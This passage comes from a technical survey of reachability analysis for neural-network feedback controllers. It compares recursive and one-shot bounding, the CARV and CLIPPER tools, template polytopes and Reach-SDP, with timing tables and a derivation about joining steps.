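The second problem with k = 3 is that the box at step 6 has half-width 2, even though it comes from a joint calculation. This is because the analysis restarts at step 3, when the square stands on its corner and a box fits it badly. With k = 2, the analysis restarts only when the square lies flat and the box fits exactly. For separable verifiers, removing a restart is guaranteed not to loosen the bounds, but moving one to a different step can.

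So the advice to join as many steps as possible is sound when the calculation reaches back to the initial set, or when a longer jump only skips a restart. If the calculation must restart somewhere, the longest interval that fits in memory is not necessarily the best choice.

### Joining steps only where a check fails

A loose set does no harm unless it overlaps an unsafe region, so Rober and How's own algorithm, CARV, computes single-step sets until one fails the safety check. It then searches back, up to a chosen maximum number of steps, for a set that came from a joint calculation, and recomputes the failing set from there. If the new set still overlaps the unsafe region, CARV builds a new chain of joint calculations from the initial set, spaced so that the last one spans the maximum number of steps and ends at the failing step. With a maximum of 10 and a failure at step 35, the chain would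 run from 0 to 5, 15, 25 and 35.

| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Ground robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 29.42 s | out of memory |
| Splitting the initial set | 20.79 s | 540.10 s |
| Fixed schedule | 1.77 s, not verified | 9.71 s, not verified |
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s |

The robot times for the fixed schedule and CARV are for k = 10. In that run, CARV needed only single steps until about step 35, when the robot approached the second obstacle. It verified the robot at every tested maximum from 8 to 24, but a higher maximum helped on harder problems. With a maximum of 10, CARV could still prove safety after Rober and How enlarged the obstacles' radii by 0.20, and a maximum of 24 raised this to 0.29. They give 0.33 as the limit for any method using boxes. They suspect that raising the maximum never turns a success into a failure, but they have not proved it.

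CARV is less useful to an engineer who wants the sets themselves, since most of them stay loose. If an obstacle moves, the engineer also has to repeat the check and perhaps the refinement. Tests on two small systems are not much evidence of how the method behaves in general.

### More recent tools

Later tools have reduced the computation needed to solve the joint problem. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) calls scalability the key challenge of joint analysis and addresses it by recording the dependencies between parts of the system. When its solver bounds one state variable several steps ahead, it leaves out the parts of the model that cannot affect that variable.

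In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) introduced CLIPPER, which combines this line of work with fast linear bound propagation on a graphics processor. Like CARV, it takes single steps by default and uses joint analysis to tighten a set that fails its check. The single-step sets supply the ranges from which CLIPPER builds its relaxations for the joint calculation. It also uses branch and bound, and can divide the range of a state variable at any step, including intermediate ones.

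Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for tools that verify neural network controllers, and they count 10 as solved. Eight of the problems have specifications that hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. The other four have false specifications, and the researchers count these as solved because CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight by the same count. On a unicycle model over 50 steps, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while the tool built on OVERT took more than four and a half hours. CORA took 13 seconds, probably because it uses richer shapes than boxes. CLIPPER failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps and on a spacecraft docking problem.

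These results don't isolate the effect of joining steps, because Akinwande and colleagues tested different relaxations and ways of splitting but did not run CLIPPER without joint analysis.

Large networks are still a serious problem. Akinwande and colleagues also tested an emergency braking system whose controller works from camera images. A network that generates an image from the distance to the obstacle stands in for the camera. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak could join at most 3 control steps of this system, and left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells in their grid of starting states undecided. CLIPPER's joint bounds here are never looser than its single-step ones, because it intersects the two sets of intermediate ranges, but it settled only 1,116 of the undecided cells. A simple argument about braking distance, which involved no network analysis, settled 1,105 of those.

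An engineer who is still training the controller may be able to avoid joint analysis. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute single-step CROWN bounds during training and penalise the controller for large boxes. They trained one unicycle controller with a strong penalty and another with a weak one. The two drove almost identically, but the recursive boxes were much tighter for the strongly penalised controller. Chaudhury and colleagues expect that getting similarly tight boxes for the other controller would take a method that needs far more computation, such as one-shot analysis, though they did not measure the difference. Their approach suits a robot that must recheck its safety while running and cannot wait several minutes for a result.

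## Choosing the bounding shape, and the comparison with Reach-SDP

An engineer can also reduce compounding errors by keeping the steps separate and choosing a richer template. If each bounding set fits the reachable set closely, the next step starts from a set that contains few unreachable states.

### Adding faces

Chen and colleagues used the triangle relaxation on their oscillator network and bounded the states first with boxes, which have four faces in the plane, and then with eight-faced polygons. The gap between the recursive and one-shot sets was smaller with eight faces, though the paper again shows the sets only in plots. This fits the proof of Lemma 1, since each extra face can rule out more states that step 1 cannot produce.

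For the turning square, adding the four diagonal directions (±1, ±1) to the four directions of the box removes the error completely. After one turn, the square's sides face along the diagonals, so the bounding set is the tilted square itself and not the larger box around it. The next turn brings the sides back to the axes. The recursive sets are therefore exact at every step, whereas the recursive boxes reached a half-width of 16 after eight steps.

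This works because of how a linear system moves directions. To place the face with direction c at the next step, recursive analysis maximises c · Ax_t, which equals (Aᵀc) · x_t. If Aᵀc is also a template direction, apart from its length, the previous set already holds the exact answer. A 45-degree turn carries the eight directions onto one another. A turn of 22.5 degrees does not, and eight such turns give these half-widths:

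| Template | Half-width after eight turns of 22.5 degrees |
|---|---|
| Box, 4 directions | 8.49 |
| 8 directions | 2.27 |
| 16 directions | 1 (exact) |

If the angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, no finite template is exact, but more directions still slow the growth.

In two dimensions, this remedy takes relatively little computation. Going from four faces to eight roughly doubles the work of recursive analysis, while one-shot analysis over eight steps needs 4.5 times as many copies of the network as recursive analysis does.

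Extra faces cannot remove every concretization error, because polytopes are convex and reachable sets may not be. An example is the system f(p, q) = (p, |p| − q), where two ReLUs compute |p|. If it starts with p in [−1, 1] and q = 0, the states after one step lie on the V-shaped line q = |p|. Any convex set that contains the V also contains the point (0, 1), halfway between its two tips, and the next step maps that point to (0, −1). The true second entry at step 2 is always 0. One-shot analysis with an exact verifier gives this value, but recursive analysis allows values down to −1 however many faces the polytope has.

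### Finding good directions in higher dimensions

A box in n dimensions has 2n faces. Adding the diagonals for every pair of coordinates gives 2n² faces, which is 8 in the plane, 32 for the cart-pole and 72 for a system with six state variables. Even then, most directions are far from the normal of any face, and the number of faces needed to have a normal within a fixed angle of every direction grows exponentially with n. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) compared boxes with polygons of 8 and 35 faces. They found that more faces gave smaller sets, but computing time grew in proportion to the number of faces.

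It therefore makes sense to choose a few directions that suit the system. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, derive them from the controller's weights, for linear systems with a ReLU controller. Their algorithm carries the face directions forward through the network:

1. At a linear layer y = Wx + b, it multiplies the matrix of directions by the pseudo-inverse of W, which it gets from a singular value decomposition. For an invertible layer, the new directions are exactly those of the transformed polytope. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, they are only a heuristic choice.
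2. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, its output is flat in some directions. The algorithm adds a pair of faces for each of these.
3. At a ReLU layer, it adds a face for each coordinate, since no output can be negative.
4. At the end, it discards one of any two directions that are nearly parallel (a cosine above 0.98, or an angle below about 11 degrees).

For the turning square, the linear rule would rotate the face directions along with the square, so four faces would be enough at every step.

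Entesari and Fazlyab then place the faces by one-shot analysis, citing Chen and colleagues. They do so because the initial set is a box, which is easy to split for branch and bound, unlike a general polytope. Since they bound each step's reachable set directly from the initial set, a badly chosen shape at one step cannot harm the next. For the same reason, their tests do not measure how much adaptive directions would narrow the gap between recursive and one-shot analysis, which Chen and colleagues had named as future work.

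The sets in Entesari and Fazlyab's plots are considerably tighter than those of earlier methods, but their method has to place many more faces. For a quadrotor with six state variables over 12 steps, it solved 426 optimisation problems in 214 seconds. A faster method, which splits the initial set and uses linear bounds, solved 12 problems per step and took 19 seconds.

A still richer description of the set can avoid concretization altogether. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes, which describe a set by continuous variables between −1 and 1, binary variables equal to −1 or 1, and linear equations between them. Such a set can be non-convex. Their description also records which initial state leads to which current state, so they get exact reachable sets for ReLU networks without building the unrolled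 network. However, every undecided ReLU at every step adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations to the description. To limit this growth, the user can cap the number of binary variables. The algorithm then keeps an exact description of the ReLUs whose triangles have the largest area, and uses the triangle for the others.

Ellipsoids need no face directions. The smallest ellipse around the turning square is a circle of radius √2, with 57% more area than the square. Turning the circle leaves it unchanged, so recursive analysis adds this extra area only once and the error never grows. To handle ellipsoids, a verifier has to work with quadratic inequalities, which Reach-SDP does.

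### How Reach-SDP works

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, bound the states of a linear system with a neural controller:

x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + c_t

Here u_t is the output of a ReLU network, clipped to the actuator's limits. Two extra ReLU layers do this, so the verifier can treat the clipping as part of the network.

A ReLU with input v and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y² = vy, and these three conditions together describe it exactly. Hu and colleagues add a condition for each pair of ReLUs i and j, which holds because the slope of the function is always between 0 and 1:

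(y_j − y_i)² ≤ (y_j − y_i)(v_j − v_i)

Now collect the state, all the ReLU outputs and the number 1 in a single vector z. Every quadratic expression in these quantities can be written zᵀMz for some matrix M. The method uses three such matrices:

- M_in, for which zᵀM_in z ≥ 0 whenever the state lies in the input set;
- M_net, a weighted sum of the ReLU conditions, for which zᵀM_net z ≥ 0 whenever the ReLU outputs are correct;
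- M_out, for which zᵀM_out z ≤ 0 means that the next state lies in the proposed bounding set.

The solver looks for weights and a bounding set such that M_in + M_net + M_out is negative semidefinite, meaning that zᵀ(M_in + M_net + M_out)z ≤ 0 for every z. For a real transition, zᵀM_in z and zᵀM_net z are at least zero, so zᵀM_out z must be at most zero, and the next state is inside the set. This search is a semidefinite program, which solvers handle reliably, but slowly when the matrices are large. Finding a bounding ellipsoid takes one program per step, which minimises the ellipsoid's volume, and finding a polytope takes one program per face. Hu and colleagues apply the method recursively.

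Hu and colleagues tested both shapes. Their first system was a double integrator whose controller had two hidden layers, with 10 and 5 units. For starting positions in [2.5, 3] and velocities in [−0.25, 0.25], they proved that every trajectory stays within the state limits and has both position and velocity within 0.25 of zero after six steps. Their polygons had the same eight directions that make the turning square exact, and fit the true sets closely. The second system was a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two layers of 32 units. Its motion is nonlinear in the tilt angles, but becomes linear if the tangents of those angles serve as the control inputs. They proved that the quadrotor reaches a target region from any state in a starting ellipsoid after ten steps of 0.1 seconds. They prefer ellipsoids for such systems because good face directions are hard to find.

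### What Reach-SDP costs

Everett's group tested Reach-SDP in two 2021 studies as a baseline for their own method, Reach-LP, which replaces Reach-SDP's quadratic conditions with CROWN's linear bounds on the controller. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) is the longer study. Both studies used a double integrator over five steps and a controller with two layers of 5 units. The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1, so 0 would be ideal.

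| Method | Time, first study | Error | Time, second study | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 s | 206 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set split into 16 | 347.14 s | 19.35 | 670.26 s | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s | 848 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, initial set split into 16 | 9.87 s | 19.87 | 0.263 s | 34 |

Errors in the hundreds are far from the close fit that Hu and colleagues show. This is probably partly because the controller steers every state towards the origin, which makes the true sets tiny. The bounding shape also matters, and Everett and colleagues note that better face directions would improve both methods. In these tests the tighter relaxation reduced the error by a factor of four to eight, but splitting the initial set reduced it more, and in far less time.

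The second study also shows how much error concretization can add inside a single step. One baseline uses CROWN to bound the controller's output, then assumes that any output in that range could occur at any state. Its error was 654,556, about 400 times that of Reach-LP, which also uses CROWN but keeps the link between state and control. Lemma 1 covers this case too, since it applies to any intermediate value, not only to the states between steps.

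Reach-SDP slows down sharply as the controller gets deeper. With ten hidden layers of 5 units each, it took more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP stayed under 0.75 seconds.

### Reach-SDP and one-shot analysis side by side

Chen and colleagues cite Reach-SDP only as an example of recursive analysis and report no numerical comparison with it, although Fazlyab co-wrote both papers.

| | Reach-SDP | One-shot analysis with a separable verifier |
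|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Linear, with a neural controller and no disturbance | Any network architecture, with bounded disturbances |
| Relaxation | Quadratic conditions, which can link any two ReLUs | Exact, triangle or two lines, one layer at a time |
| Shape | Polytope with given directions, or ellipsoid | Polytope with given directions |
| Steps | One at a time | All joined |
| Cost | Same size of program at every step, but steep growth with controller size | Growth with every step |

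The published timings allow only a rough comparison of running time. Rober and How's one-shot analysis with CROWN covered 30 steps of a double integrator in 29 seconds, with a controller of 60 hidden units. On the same model of processor, Reach-SDP took 43 seconds to cover five steps with a controller of 10 hidden units. The controllers and initial sets differ, so these results do not show which method gives tighter sets. Reach-SDP has the stronger relaxation within a step, while one-shot analysis avoids losing tightness between steps, and which matters more will depend on the system.

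### Could Reach-SDP join its steps?

An engineer can write the quadratic conditions for several steps into one semidefinite program, but Theorem 1 does not establish whether the result would be tighter. This is because Reach-SDP treats all the ReLUs of the controller as one list, so its pair conditions can link units in different layers, and the definition of a separable verifier excludes such links. Whether the result is tighter depends on the shape of the intermediate set. The derivation below is not taken from either paper.

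**Ellipsoids.** Let p ≥ 0 be the quadratic inequality for the initial set, and let g_1 ≥ 0 and g_2 ≥ 0 be the weighted ReLU conditions for steps 1 and 2. Recursive analysis finds an ellipsoid for x_1, described by s_1 ≤ 0, and one for x_2, described by s_2 ≤ 0. The matrix inequality for step 1 states that, for all values of the variables,

p + g_1 + s_1 ≤ 0.

In step 2 the first ellipsoid is the input set. Hu and colleagues describe an ellipsoidal input set by −μs_1 ≥ 0, with a weight μ ≥ 0 that the solver chooses. The second inequality is therefore

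−μs_1 + g_2 + s_2 ≤ 0.

Multiply the first by μ and add the second. The terms with s_1 cancel, which leaves

μp + μg_1 + g_2 + s_2 ≤ 0.

This is a valid certificate for the two-step program, because multiplying p and g_1 by a nonnegative number gives weights that the program also allows. The joint program can therefore always return the recursive ellipsoid, and may find a smaller one. Repeating the addition extends the result to any number of steps. The joint ellipsoid never has a larger volume than the recursive one, but parts of it may lie outside the recursive one.

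**Polytopes.** The same addition fails here. Step 1 proves each face inequality separately, in the form h_i − c_i · x_1 ≥ 0. For step 2, Hu and colleagues describe the polytope by products of two such expressions,

(h_i − c_i · x_1)(h_j − c_j · x_1) ≥ 0,

and no weighted sum of the step-1 certificates cancels these products. Recursive analysis gains information here that the joint program does not have.

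This can make the joint program looser. Take x_{t+1} = ReLU(−x_t) with x_0 in [−1, 1], so that x_1 lies in [0, 1] and x_2 is always 0. Reach-SDP finds the interval [0, 1] exactly at step 1. At step 2 it can use the product x_1(1 − x_1) ≥ 0 and the ReLU condition x_2² = −x_1x_2. With s = x_1 + 2x_2, these give

2x_2 ≤ 2x_2 + x_1(1 − x_1) − 4(x_2² + x_1x_2) = s − s² ≤ 1/4,

so the recursive bound on x_2 is at most 1/8.

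The joint program cannot prove any bound below 1/2. Consider the values (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1) for (x_0, x_1, x_2). The second is impossible, since a ReLU never outputs −1. But when averaged over the two points, every quadratic expression the joint program uses has the required sign, including the pair condition between x_1 and x_2. A certificate must hold at both points and so also on average, which means its bound must be at least the average of x_2, which is 1/2.

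This is consistent with the first result, even though an interval is also a one-dimensional ellipsoid, because the ellipsoid program cannot certify [0, 1] at step 1. The smallest interval it can certify is [−1, 1].

The engineer can restore the guarantee by adding the products for the intermediate polytope to the joint program, because every recursive certificate for the last step is then also a joint certificate. Intersecting the joint and recursive sets also restores it, as it did for CROWN.

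The larger obstacle is computing time. Everett and colleagues suggest computing several steps at once as future work, but joining five steps of their small controller gives 50 ReLUs, as many as a single step with the ten-layer controller. The number of possible pair conditions rises from 45 for one step to 1,225 for five. If the 800-second test also covered five steps, the fifth joint set alone would take at least 160 seconds, almost four times as long as all five recursive steps together.
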